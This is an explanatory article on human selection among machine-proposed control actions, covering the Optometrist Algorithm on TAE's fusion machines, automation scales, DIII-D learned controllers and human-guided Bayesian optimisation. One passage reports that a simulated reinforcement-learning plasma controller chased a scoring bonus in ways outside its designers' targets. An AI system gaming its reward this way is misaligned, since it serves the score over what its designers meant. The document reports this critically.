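# Human Selection Among Machine-Proposed Control Actions in Complex Dynamical Systems

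## What it means to control a system by choosing from a machine's proposals

In September 2015 a computer program proposed settings for C-2U, an experimental fusion machine at Tri Alpha Energy. C-2U tested each proposal in a "shot", a burst of plasma lasting about ten milliseconds. After each shot an operator compared its measurements with those of an earlier reference shot and kept the shot that looked better, and the program based its next proposal on that one. Baltz, Trask and colleagues (2017), in *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment*, called this the Optometrist Algorithm, after the eye test in which a patient repeatedly picks the clearer of two lenses.

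C-2U is a dynamical system, meaning its state at any moment depends on its earlier states and on what people and machines have done to it since. Power grids, refineries and the plasmas that etch computer chips are also dynamical systems. A controller is the person, circuit or program that chooses the inputs that steer such a system. Many automatic controllers adjust those inputs to keep a value at a target, called the set point, such as 20 °C for a room thermostat. A candidate action is a control setting or step that a machine has proposed but nobody has adopted yet. It can be as small as a new set point for one valve or as large as a recipe that changes twenty settings at once.

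### The proposal loop

Control by choosing from proposals runs in a loop.

1. Instruments measure the state of the system, or as much of it as they can reach.
2. A program works out one or more candidate actions from those measurements and from its record of past trials.
3. A screen displays the candidates, often with a predicted result beside each.
4. A person chooses one, or refuses them all.
5. The equipment carries out the chosen action.
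6. Instruments record what happened.
7. The program adds the result to its record and proposes again.

On C-2U the order differed a little, since the operator chose after the shot had run.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, wrote a loop of this kind as a set of equations and tested it on a game in which players fight a wildfire. At time step *t* the system is in state *Z<sub>t</sub>*. The person sees that state. The program sees only a summary of it, *S<sub>t</sub>*, which may leave things out. From the summary the program draws up an action set *C<sub>t</sub>*, the limited group of actions from which the person may choose. The person then takes an action *A<sub>t</sub>*, which depends on *Z<sub>t</sub>*, on *C<sub>t</sub>* and on some randomness in human decisions, and the system moves on:

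*Z<sub>t+1</sub>* = *f*(*Z<sub>t</sub>*, *A<sub>t</sub>*, *U<sub>t</sub>*)

*U<sub>t</sub>* stands for chance events in the system. The formula for the next state includes the chosen action, and this separates control from one-off judgements. Someone who sorts photographs with a program's help can mislabel one without changing the next, but an operator who picks badly starts the next decision from a worse state, and the program computes its next candidates from that state too. For this reason, Straitouri and colleagues score a player on the sum of all rewards over the game, with each step's reward multiplied by a further factor of 0.99. A reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so an action that looks good now can easily be the wrong choice.

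The operator's choice also affects what data the program gets. Each trial adds a result only for the action that ran, so if an operator always turns down unusual proposals, the program gets no data on what they would have done. In *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian optimisation at DIII-D, an American tokamak (a fusion machine that confines plasma in a magnetic ring). This search method fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. They updated the model after every shot, using the heating the plasma had actually received because this could differ considerably from the heating requested. The machine also changed from shot to shot. Some experiments deliberately put impurities into the plasma, which can alter how later plasmas behave, and heating beams fail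 or go out for repair.

### Three ways to divide the decisions

In human-selected control, the machine proposes actions and a person decides which one the system carries out or keeps. In fully automatic control, the machine proposes and carries out actions without a person choosing between them. Hybrid control divides decisions between the person and the machine according to the phase, the situation or a limit on the choices.

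People still make many decisions before a fully automatic controller runs. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) began with a designer's objectives for the plasma's current, position and shape. They combined these into a reward function, a formula that scores the state of the plasma at each moment, and trained a neural network in a simulator to earn a high score. On the real machine, a Swiss tokamak called TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over to the network at a preset time. The network then commanded 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. People had set the goal, but nobody chose among possible actions, so the control was not human-selected. The same is true of a thermostat, whose user only sets the temperature.

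The DIII-D experiments of Sonker and colleagues come closer to hybrid control. Before a shot, researchers typically choose the gas flows, plasma density and shape by hand, based on what worked earlier, and set a target for the plasma pressure. A feedback loop adjusts the machine towards that target during the shot. The optimisation program set one more input before each shot, the aim of the microwave sources that heat the plasma, and this stayed fixed while the shot ran.

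In human-selected control, an operator may either approve or refuse a single proposal or choose among several, and these are different jobs. An operator given a single proposal compares it with what would follow a refusal, which is either keeping the old setting or working out an action by hand. With several proposals, the operator compares them with one another and can reject the machine's top-ranked one without having to devise a substitute. It also matters whether the operator can refuse them all. In the wildfire game, the player had to take an action from the set offered, so when the set contained only one action, control was fully automatic even though a person clicked the button.

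### Where these arrangements sit on the levels of automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe such divisions by level of automation, on a scale from manual control to control with no human part. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table condenses the scale's ten levels and sets the arrangements beside them. The wording of the scale has changed over the years, and for the lower levels the table follows the revised version in PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers.

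| Rung | Division of the work | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole task except the physical operation | Manual control |
| 2–3 | The computer suggests options and the person selects | Human-selected, several candidates |
| 4 | The computer suggests options and recommends one | Human-selected, with a favourite marked |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and performs it if the person approves | Human-selected, one candidate |
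| 6 | The computer chooses an action and performs it unless the person stops it in time | Borderline |
| 7–10 | The computer chooses and acts; the person hears of it afterwards or not at all | Fully automatic |

At the sixth level, the person has no say in practice if the time allowed for a veto is shorter than the time it takes to read the display. Hybrid control has no level of its own, because one plant can operate at the fifth level for its set points and at the tenth for the valves that follow them.

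Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four kinds of work that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Human-selected control automates much of the analysis and often the implementation, but only part of the selection, since the machine draws up the options and a person chooses one. Many workplaces do the reverse. In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) drew on a large survey of German workers and found that in a substantial part of automation, the machine makes the decision and the worker, though still in the loop, only carries it out.

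Each level on an automation scale specifies which tasks fall to the human and which to the machine, but researchers dispute whether it also predicts how well the work will go. Experimenters have varied the level and measured the results, as in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Jamieson and Skraaning, however, call the predictive value of such scales questionable and doubt that they are useful for designing highly automated systems. Sheridan concedes the point about design in his book and adds that the 1978 report was never meant to give such guidance.

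### Choosing before or after the trial

A person can choose among proposed actions before or after they are executed. In the wildfire game the person chose before, relying on predictions because nobody had tried the actions. C-2U had the person choose after execution, by comparing the measured results and picking the action to build on.

Choice before execution takes one trial per decision, however many candidates the screen shows, and lets the operator refuse a dangerous candidate before it does harm. But it relies on the model's predictions, and if they are wrong for all the candidates, the operator needs some other knowledge of the system to notice. Choice after execution replaces the predictions with measurements, but it requires a trial for every candidate and can't prevent damage from the trial itself. Baltz and colleagues warned that an unsafe combination of settings may not be apparent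 until the shot has run. At that point, the operator can only keep the search from building on those settings.

Choice after execution also needs a system that can return to roughly the same starting point, such as a plasma machine firing repeated shots or a chip plant processing one wafer after another. A grid operator cannot run the same evening twice under two switching plans and keep the better one. This kind of choice fits awkwardly on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, which is based on the person deciding before the machine acts. On C-2U, the operator had nothing to select within a single shot, but the operator's selections over a day of shots steered the whole search.

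### How much time a choice needs

Whether a person can choose depends first on how fast the system changes. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) lists how often the machine-learning controllers at DIII-D must update.

| Task during a shot | Control cycle |
|---|---|
| Predicting bursts at the plasma's edge (edge-localised modes) | 2 ms |
| Controlling waves driven by fast ions (Alfvén eigenmodes) | about 5 ms |
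| Avoiding magnetic islands that can end the shot (tearing modes) | under 10 ms |
| Controlling how plasma properties vary from centre to edge | 20 ms |
| Controlling the overall plasma pressure | 50 ms |

A person needs about 200 milliseconds to press a button when an expected light comes on, which is as long as four of the slowest cycles in the table. Warnings of a tearing mode come roughly 200 milliseconds ahead, so the time would run out before anyone had read one option. Edge bursts are forecast about 8 milliseconds ahead, which Chen and colleagues consider barely enough even for the coils that suppress them. Loss of vertical position happens faster still, on a scale of microseconds. The smallest network Chen and colleagues timed responded within 3.6 microseconds in 99% of cycles. Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines do best assigned quick response to control signals to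 machines and the exercise of judgement to people.

Between shots, however, people have minutes to act. C-2U could fire about every eight minutes, and Sonker and colleagues had a few minutes between experiments at DIII-D. That was too little time to retrain their neural network, and a handful of new shots held too little data for retraining anyway. But they had enough time to update the simpler statistical model and pick new settings. People also use the time between shots for repairs. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a software framework that runs prediction and control models during the shot. If an essential measurement is missing, the model that needs it usually does not run, and control room staff learn which input had problems so that they can deal with it before the next shot.

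Industrial plants have a similar split. Automatic loops hold temperatures and flows from second to second, while the set points they follow may stay fixed for minutes or hours, which is long enough for an operator to consider a proposed change. So the speed of a process rules out human selection only within the fast loops, and a person may still have plenty of time to choose what those loops should aim for.

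### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether a person's choice improves on automatic or hybrid control, an experimenter has to meet four conditions, each of which is easy to break: run the arrangements on the same system, give them the same goal, set the same limit on trials, and count the person's time.

Comparing two methods on the same system means testing them on the same machine in the same condition. Sonker and colleagues found settings that kept the plasma stable in four of eight shots and reported a 117% improvement over historical shots in the same configuration, which implies a historical success rate of about 23%. With only eight shots, the exact 95% confidence interval for the new success rate runs from about 16% to 84%, which includes 23%. The historical shots also came from other days, on a machine whose hardware changes often. The result is encouraging for their method,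 but alternating the new method with the old one on the same day would have given much stronger evidence.

A change in the goal is harder to notice. An operator may see something promising halfway through an experiment and start to pursue it, as operators using the Optometrist Algorithm were free to do. An automatic optimiser with a fixed score cannot change its goal in this way. This freedom may be the best argument for involving a person, but it makes the operator's final score hard to compare with the optimiser's unless the experimenter chooses in advance a measure for judging both.

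A study comparing human-selected and automatic searches should report both the number of trials and the time taken, because a person's choices can slow the search. Suppose a simulator completes one trial a second and a person takes thirty seconds over each choice. In an hour, the automatic search gets 3,600 trials and the human-selected search fewer than 120, so the human-selected search will look better in a comparison at equal trials than in one at equal hours. On a plasma machine that needs eight minutes between shots anyway, the person can choose during the wait, which takes up working time but doesn't reduce the number of trials.

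The program that makes the proposals should also be the same in every arm of the comparison. If the operators choose from a new program's candidates while the automatic arm runs an old program, a gain may come entirely from better proposals. Straitouri and colleagues met this condition in a study where 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of the wildfire game. The study compared people playing alone, the AI agent playing alone, and people choosing from sets drawn up by the same agent. This design can detect complementarity, which means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. It is far easier to arrange in a game, where every player can start from the same fire, than on a tokamak or in a refinery, where an experimenter can at best switch between arrangements in random order and hope that the equipment drifts slowly.

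## Choosing between plasma shots with the Optometrist Algorithm

C-2U confined a field-reversed configuration, a spinning plasma shaped like an American football, whose own electric current produces part of the magnetic field that holds it together. For each shot, the machine made a blob of plasma at each end and drove them into each other at more than 600,000 miles per hour. Six beams of hydrogen atoms then heated the merged plasma. Tri Alpha's physicists could change more than a thousand settings but had no way to calculate good values. Baltz (2017), in *So there I was, firing a megawatt plasma collider at work*, explained that because the ions were three times as hot as the electrons and the plasma did not behave like a fluid, a simulation would have had to follow individual particles, which was beyond even Google's computers.

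The search therefore had to be done on the machine itself, which could fire one shot every eight minutes, or at most 60 in an eight-hour shift. Testing a single change to each of a thousand settings would have taken about 17 days at that rate. By then the electrodes would have worn and the vacuum would have changed. The tests would also have missed every effect that depends on changing two settings together.

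### Reducing the number of settings

Baltz and colleagues first reduced the search space by grouping 145 of the machine's settings under 23 meta-parameters. Each meta-parameter is a single number, and most of them change a group of settings at once.

| Group | Machine settings | Meta-parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages that form the plasma | 34 | 4 |
| Timings that form the plasma | 80 | 4 |
| Gas pressure and gas timing | 12 | 2 |
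| Magnets that hold the plasma | 7 | 7 |
| Mirror fields at the two ends | 4 | 2 |
| Electrical biasing at the two ends | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 145 | 23 |

One meta-parameter, called acceleration, stretches or shrinks the firing times of the coils that push the plasma towards the middle. Adjusting the two ends of the machine separately raised the number of meta-parameters to 29, but the team seldom needed to. Most runs used about 20, and many used only 17.

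People chose this grouping before the first shot, and it limited what the search could find. If the best plasma needed one coil to fire at a different time from its neighbours, the search could not have found it with any number of shots.

### One round of the search

Each day began with a few repeats of recent shots, fewer than ten, and the operator chose the best of them as the reference. The program then drew a random direction **g** with one component for each of the *N* meta-parameters. It drew from a multivariate Student-t distribution:

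*p*(**g**) = Γ((ν + *N*)/2) / [Γ(ν/2) (πν)<sup>*N*/2</sup>] × [1 + **g**<sup>T</sup>**g**/ν]<sup>−(ν + *N*)/2</sup>

The formula depends only on the length of **g**, so the program was equally likely to step in any direction. Very long steps are common at ν = 1 and become rare as ν grows and the distribution approaches a bell curve. Baltz and colleagues chose ν = *N* as a compromise. With 20 meta-parameters, about one step in 26 is more than one and a half times the usual length, compared with about one in 900 for a bell curve. Over 150 shots, this gives about six long steps, where a bell curve would probably have produced none.

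The program applied the step as a relative change to the reference settings **x**:

**x**<sub>new</sub> = **x**<sub>ref</sub> ∘ (1 + η**g**)

Here η is the step size and ∘ means multiplying component by component. Because the changes are relative, settings measured in microseconds and volts can use the same step size, but a setting of exactly zero can never change.

Suppose η is 0.05 and three components of **g** are −1.0, 0.6 and 1.4. An acceleration of 1.00 becomes 1.00 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.95. A gas pressure of 40 units becomes 40 × 1.03 = 41.2, and a bias of 800 volts becomes 800 × 1.07 = 856. The program then translates the meta-parameters back into machine settings. An acceleration of 0.95 changes coil timings of 0, 2 and 4 microseconds to 0, 1.9 and 3.8.

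After C-2U fired with the new settings, the operator compared the result with the reference shot on a display of initial conditions, confinement times and stability. The operator could call the new shot better, worse or "about the same". "About the same" meant there was an even chance that a repeat would be as good as the reference. The new shot became the reference unless the operator called it worse.

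### Keeping about one shot in three

If the operator accepts nearly everything, the steps are probably too timid, and if the operator accepts almost nothing, they are probably too long. The program therefore adjusted the step size after each answer:

η<sub>*t*</sub> = *A* exp(γ<sub>*t*</sub>)

*A* is a baseline. The exponent γ rises by α when the operator prefers the new shot and falls by β otherwise. If the operator accepts a fraction *P* of shots, γ changes on average by *P*α − (1 − *P*)β per shot. It stops drifting when that average is zero, which gives

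*P* = β / (α + β)

Baltz and colleagues set β to half of α, so *P* = 0.5/1.5, or one third. With α = 0.2, an accepted shot raises a step size of 0.05 to about 0.061 and a rejected one lowers it to about 0.045. One acceptance and two rejections return the step size exactly to where it started. The acceptance rate moves back toward one third as long as longer steps spoil the plasma more often, because a run of acceptances lengthens the steps until acceptances become rarer. For *P* to be the actual acceptance rate, "about the same" must also count as a preference for the new shot.

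The acceptance rule resembles the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing random samples from a probability distribution. In its simplest form, that algorithm proposes a random step and compares the probabilities of the new and old points. It always moves to a more probable point, and it moves to a point half as probable half the time. Because it sometimes accepts a less probable point, it can leave a minor peak and find a higher one. On C-2U, the answer "about the same" made this possible by letting a slightly worse shot become the reference. Baltz described the method as a sampler whose likelihood function is in the physicist's mind.

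Unlike the Optometrist Algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings computes the ratio of two probabilities, and in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its probability. An operator supplies no such ratio, and on C-2U the step size kept changing and the goal could change too, so the visited settings do not follow any known distribution. Clearly worse shots also had no chance of acceptance, whereas Metropolis–Hastings gives them a small one. The search could therefore cross a wide band of poor settings only with a single step long enough to jump it. The rule makes getting stuck on local peaks less likely, which is a weaker claim than Baltz and colleagues' statement that it avoids getting stuck.

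### Loading nine choices in advance

There were eight minutes between shots. The first analysis of the data took several of those minutes, and the operator could not judge the shot until the analysis finished. That left two or three minutes to generate new settings and enter them into the control system.

The team removed the bottleneck by computing the proposals beforehand. This was possible because the program used only the operator's answer from each shot. It chose directions at random, and the step size depended only on earlier answers. Starting from a known reference, the program computed its next proposal for both an acceptance and a rejection, then repeated this for each proposal, nine levels deep. Nine two-way choices have 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible outcomes, and the team loaded trees of 512 shots. The operator took one branch after each shot, so a tree lasted about 72 minutes and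 most of its settings never ran.

The operator could give three answers, but the tree split only two ways because "better" and "about the same" led down the same branch. The team tried trees with more branches, which required finer judgements from the operator, and found no additional benefit.

Computing everything in advance meant that the program received very little information. C-2U had more than a thousand channels of physics measurements, but the search used only one yes or no per shot, so the operator had to do all the interpretation.

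### The campaign of September 2015

The team used the algorithm on seven days over three and a half weeks, firing 150 shots with it and about 40 more to set the daily references. The first goal was to keep the plasma stable for longer, whatever the ion temperature. In a normal shot the plasma stayed stable for a few milliseconds while its ions gradually cooled.

During the search, the operator noticed that the plasma's total energy briefly rose in some shots. Nobody had expected C-2U's beams to add energy faster than the plasma lost it. The team changed its goal to pursue this rise.

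The best result was shot 46366. After 1.5 milliseconds its ions had reached 680 electronvolts (one electronvolt corresponds to about 11,600 °C), compared with 370 in a typical shot. By 3 milliseconds they were near 1,000. The electrons were only slightly hotter than usual, at 125 electronvolts against 110. A typical plasma lost between 0.6 and 1 megawatt overall, while this one gained more than 0.1 megawatts, and its energy rose for about two milliseconds.

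Picking the winner from many noisy comparisons tends to favour shots that went well by chance, but repeated results make that explanation unlikely here. Energy also rose in a repeat on the same day, in one further step of the algorithm, and in two direct repeats three days later. Shot 46226 had begun to show the same behaviour three days before the record, and the team saw it more than ten times before moving on to other objectives.

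### How far the energy loss fell

In their abstract, Baltz and colleagues report a fall of more than 50% in the energy loss rate. Their figures for the plasma as a whole show a smaller fall. They describe the plasma's energy *E* with the equation

*dE*/*dt* = (ν<sub>heat</sub> − ν<sub>loss</sub>) *E*

The heating was the same in the record shots as in typical ones, so the difference between their energy curves comes from a difference in energy loss. The loss rate fell from about 1,250 per second to 1,000 or less, a drop of at least about 20%. Without heating, a plasma would lose 63% of its energy in about 0.8 milliseconds at the old rate and in 1 millisecond or more at the new one.

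The larger figure comes from the rate of heat loss by electron conduction, which fell from 2,400 to 1,200 per second. This is consistent with the overall drop of 250. The ions were about four times as hot as the electrons, so the electrons held only about a fifth of the thermal energy, and a fifth of 1,200 is 240. Baltz and colleagues inferred the halving without carrying out a complete power balance. They found the losses from escaping particles and radiation unchanged, treated heat conduction by the ions as negligible, and attributed the improvement to the electrons.

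### Whether the operator's choices made the difference

The campaign shows that the method can find a new kind of plasma on a difficult machine, but not that human choice beat automation, because the team ran no shots under any other arrangement. The team could have compared the method with an automatic version, in which the program took the same kind of random steps but accepted or rejected each shot by a fixed score, such as how long the plasma stayed stable. It could also have given physicists the same number of shots to set the machine by hand. Even a version that accepted a third of the shots at random would have been useful, since long random steps from a good reference might have led to the new plasma without human choice.

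The machine's own history is the closest substitute for a comparison arm in which experts worked without the algorithm. Baltz and colleagues plotted more than 1,800 shots, and net heating first appeared in the series found with the algorithm. But physicists had not spent the earlier shots looking for net heating, and the condition of the machine kept changing. The shot that Baltz and colleagues use as "typical", number 47778, has a higher number than the record shot, which suggests that it ran later, so it is a poor guide to what manual tuning had achieved before September 2015.

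Baltz nevertheless called the result a classic case of humans and computers doing better together than either could have done alone. Nobody tested this claim of complementarity. He argued that rising energy was hard to write into an objective function because it was not necessarily expected, so an expert had to notice it. This is a good reason to have an expert watch the experiment, but a weaker one for having the expert judge every shot. Total energy is an ordinary measurement, so once the operator had seen it rise, a program could have scored the remaining shots on it. A program judging the shots, with a physicist free to change how it scored them, might have found the same plasma.

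Baltz and colleagues gave two reasons for using a person, one of which was the lack of an agreed measure of success. According to Baltz, even Tri Alpha's physicists disagreed about what a "good" plasma was, and people who write down an objective often find that its optimum is not what they meant, so they add a term and start again. Letting an expert judge the shots directly avoids this cycle. But if experts disagree, the course of the search depends on who is on shift, and the team did not report whether two operators would have kept the same shots.

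The other reason was that nobody fully knew which settings would damage the machine. The limits shifted as the team modified the hardware and as the vacuum and vessel walls changed, and a bad proposal could have set the work back by weeks or months. An operator could reject a shot that produced an excellent plasma but a dangerously high electrode current, whereas a score based on the plasma alone would have favored it. But the operator chose only after the shot had run, so rejecting it couldn't prevent damage from that shot.

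### The algorithm on later machines

Tri Alpha, now called TAE Technologies, replaced C-2U with a larger machine, C-2W, also known as "Norman". *Another Step Towards Breakeven Fusion* (Baltz, 2021) describes a revised algorithm for it. Physicists still compared pairs of shots, but the program now fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes or no, to their decisions. It used this model to guide the next trials, balancing settings the expert would probably like against less familiar ones. The expert could still look beyond any single measurement and consider later shots. For example, a much denser but slightly colder plasma may be the better choice because it leads to later improvements.

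When the team applied the algorithm to the coils that form the plasma, it found a new timing sequence that almost tripled the plasma's lifetime. Norman eventually held a stable plasma for 30 milliseconds, as long as its power systems allowed. Roche, Gota and colleagues called the algorithm integral to the process in *The Optimization of the C-2W Experimental Device for Energetic, Long-Lived Plasma*. In *Overview of C-2W*, TAE's researchers more cautiously attributed the improvement over C-2U "in part" to Google's optimisation.

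The cautious wording is better because Norman was a nearly complete rebuild, with new power supplies and a new vacuum system, so comparing the two machines cannot isolate the algorithm's contribution. The jump in lifetime when the team first used the new timing sequence is stronger evidence for the search, but here too the team ran no comparison without the physicists. Google also owns stock and warrants in TAE.

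Later hardware may have removed much of the problem. On C-2U, 126 of the 145 settings behind the meta-parameters were for forming the plasma. TAE Technologies announced in *TAE shortens device roadmap, prepares for commercial era* (2025) that its Norm machine had formed a field-reversed configuration with neutral beams alone.

### Automatic control during the shot

Most work on tokamaks since 2022 has aimed at fully automatic control within the shot. Degrave and colleagues ran a neural network on TCV that was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn a high score, and other groups then took up the method. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) list its use for magnetic control on TCV, DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U, and for avoiding instabilities at DIII-D. *Highest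 fusion performance without harmful edge energy bursts in tokamak* (2024) describes another automated system, used on DIII-D and the Korean tokamak KSTAR, that adapts magnetic fields in real time to prevent bursts at the plasma's edge.

PACMAN, the DIII-D software framework, shows what people still do around such controllers. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* covers five experiments. In one, a network estimated the probability of a tearing mode. When the probability passed 10%, one microwave source switched from its normal task to the layer of plasma where the instability forms, and at 20% a second source followed. Another controller suppressed Alfvén waves by changing the beam power according to

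Δ*P* = *K* × (target amplitude − measured amplitude)

The physicist chose which type of wave to act on and tuned the gain *K*. The controller then adjusted the beams within fixed limits on their power and on how fast that power could change.

In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) took on a harder task at DIII-D, controlling how the plasma's rotation or electron temperature varies from centre to edge. They trained a model of the plasma on about 16,000 past shots, trained the controllers inside that model, and tried each controller on one real shot. The typical error in rotation was 27 kilometres per second, about 20% of the average target. For temperature it was 0.72 kiloelectronvolts, or 52%, and the plasma stayed too hot on average. The researchers present both shots as demonstrations and compared neither with another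 controller. The shots show that a learned controller can run on the real machine, but temperature control was far from accurate.

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) reports work done entirely in simulation, on a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. One controller adjusted the plasma current, beam power and elongation every half second to reach targets for the stored energy and the safety factor, which describes how tightly the magnetic field lines twist. In one test, the researchers added a false offset to the energy measurement, and the controller still responded appropriately to the reading it received. This kind of feedback moves the reading back towards its target but leaves the true energy wrong by roughly the size of the offset, so a person or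 another system has to detect the faulty instrument.

### Automatic choice between shots

The Bayesian optimisation of Sonker, Capone and colleagues is the DIII-D work closest to the Optometrist Algorithm, because it also changes settings from one shot to the next. On C-2U, the program proposed settings at random and a physicist judged the results. The DIII-D program used a model of past shots to propose heating profiles. Each result was judged by the time until a tearing mode appeared, and nobody chose among candidate profiles.

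This was possible because the physicists agreed on what they wanted. They recreated an old shot, 180636, that had developed a tearing mode, then let the program vary the microwave heating while they held the other settings fixed. The comparison group was 61 earlier shots in which people had chosen the heating profile by hand. Of those, 47 developed tearing modes, after an average stable time of 2,424 milliseconds. The program's eight shots averaged 3,339 milliseconds. Eight shots are too few to prove an improvement, but Sonker, Capone and colleagues could compare them with hand-chosen settings under similar conditions, which the C-2U campaign could not do.

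| Work | What the program sets | What physicists still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Baltz and colleagues, C-2U | The next shot's settings, at random | The meta-parameters, the goal and which shot to keep |
| Baltz, C-2W | The next shot's settings, guided by past choices | The goal and which shot to keep |
| *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* | Heating, gas and microwave aim during the shot | Targets, gains, forecast horizons and which controllers run |
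| Sonker, Hu and colleagues, DIII-D | Beam power, microwave power and gas during the shot | The target profile and the weights in the training score |
| Sonker, Capone and colleagues, DIII-D | The microwave heating profile before each shot | The starting shot, pressure target, gas flows, density and shape |
| Choi and colleagues, simulation | Current, beam power and elongation | Targets for stored energy and safety factor |
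| Adishchev and colleagues, simulation | Coil currents and gas every millisecond | Target curves for current, density and shape |

### Writing the physicist's judgement into a score

For the machines listed below the two C-2 machines in the table, physicists set a target beforehand and a formula measures the distance from it, so they no longer judge each shot for the program. Baltz and colleagues doubted that anyone could write such a formula for C-2U. Adishchev and colleagues show how far designers have come in writing these formulas and where the approach still fails.

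In a simulated start of a shot on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, the controller must raise the current, enlarge the plasma and detach it from the wall. It has to meet several goals at once, and each goal *k* has a score *r<sub>k</sub>* between 0 and 1. The combined score is an average that weights each *r<sub>k</sub>* by exp(−5*r<sub>k</sub>*). This gives the worst score the most influence, so the controller gains most by improving it. A plain average would let the controller neglect one goal and make up for it on another. If two goals score 0.9 and 0.3, the plain average is 0.6, but the combined score is only about 0.33.

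The controller detached the plasma from the wall in 86% of 1,024 simulated scenarios and kept it detached to the end in 58%. At the highest currents, from 300 to 350 kiloamperes, it kept the plasma detached to the end in 28%. Adishchev and colleagues believe that many of the failed scenarios were physically impossible or beyond what the machine could do without extra heating. A designer can use this map of successes and failures to choose which scenario to run.

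The controller did some things that were not in the designer's targets. Detaching the plasma earned a large bonus, and around the time of detachment the controller stretched the plasma much faster than the target curve specified. Adishchev and colleagues argue that this makes the transition smoother, which may be true, but the bonus caused the behaviour. In the three scenarios they examined closely, the safety factor at the centre of the plasma also settled at 0.5 to 0.6. When this factor is below 1, tokamak plasmas usually develop sawteeth, which are repeated collapses of the core temperature. The score did not include the central safety factor, so it gave no reward for raising it, but a physicist comparing two shots could have rejected the one with the lower value.

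## Choosing among experiments proposed by Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation, the method used for DIII-D's microwave settings, learns from each measured result, whereas the first Optometrist Algorithm learned only a yes or no from each shot. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it as the most widely used algorithmic approach in self-driving laboratories, where robots carry out the experiments that a program selects. The standard method is fully automatic, but several research groups have had a person decide which of the proposed experiments to run. Their results include some figures for how good that person's choices have to be.

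### How the method picks a trial

Suppose a chemist wants the temperature and feed rate that give the highest yield. Each experiment takes a week, and nobody has a formula for the yield. Bayesian optimisation replaces the missing formula with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a bell-curve prediction of the result at any setting **x**. The user supplies a starting guess *m*(**x**) for the result, often a constant, and a kernel *k*(**x**, **x′**), which specifies how closely the results at two settings should resemble each other. Most kernels give high values to settings that lie close together. After trials at settings **X** with results **y**, the prediction at a new setting has this mean and variance:

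*μ*(**x**) = *m*(**x**) + *k*(**x**, **X**) (**K** + **N**)<sup>−1</sup> (**y** − *m*(**X**))

*σ*²(**x**) = *k*(**x**, **x**) − *k*(**x**, **X**) (**K** + **N**)<sup>−1</sup> *k*(**X**, **x**)

**K** holds the kernel values between the settings already tried, and **N** represents measurement noise. The first formula corrects the starting guess by how far earlier results departed from it, giving more weight to trials that resemble **x**. The second starts from the uncertainty before any trials and subtracts the amount by which the trials have reduced it at **x**. The second formula does not include the results **y**, so with a fixed kernel, uncertainty about a setting falls only when somebody runs a trial there or nearby.

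Suppose a model starts with a guess of 0 and a variance of 1 at every setting, and one noiseless trial gives a result of 2. With the common kernel exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance between two settings, the model predicts 1.21 at a distance of 1 from the trial, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At a distance of 3 it predicts 0.02, with a standard deviation of almost 1, so the trial barely changes the starting guess and variance there.

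A utility function then turns each prediction into a score. The best-known one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new trial should beat the best result so far, *f**, if a trial that falls short counts as zero:

EI(**x**) = (*μ* − *f**) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), with *z* = (*μ* − *f**)/*σ*

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ is the area to the left of *z*. If the best yield so far is 10, a setting with a predicted yield of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.54. A setting with a predicted yield of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 0.96. The second setting will probably yield less than 10, but it scores higher because its yield could be much greater than 10. Another common score, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of *σ* to *μ*, and a larger multiple makes the search more exploratory.

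Standard Bayesian optimisation runs the trial with the highest score, adds the result to the data and repeats. The model contains only the kernel and the measurements, so nothing else the chemist knows about the reaction affects the search.

### Building a list worth choosing from

In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) designed a way to use that knowledge without asking the expert for numbers. They hypothesised that people are better at choosing between a few distinct options than at picking a point on a continuous scale. The four highest-scoring trials would usually be nearly identical settings around the same peak, so showing an expert those four would not help.

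Their program first finds **x***, the trial with the highest utility. It then looks for *p* − 1 alternatives to complete a list of *p* trials, judging each possible set by the sum of the alternatives' utilities and the determinant of the covariance matrix of the whole list, including **x***. For two options with variance 1 and covariance *c*, this determinant is 1 − *c*², which is 0 for identical options, about 0.1 when *c* is 0.95 and 0.96 when *c* is 0.2. For longer lists, too, the determinant is zero if any two options are identical.

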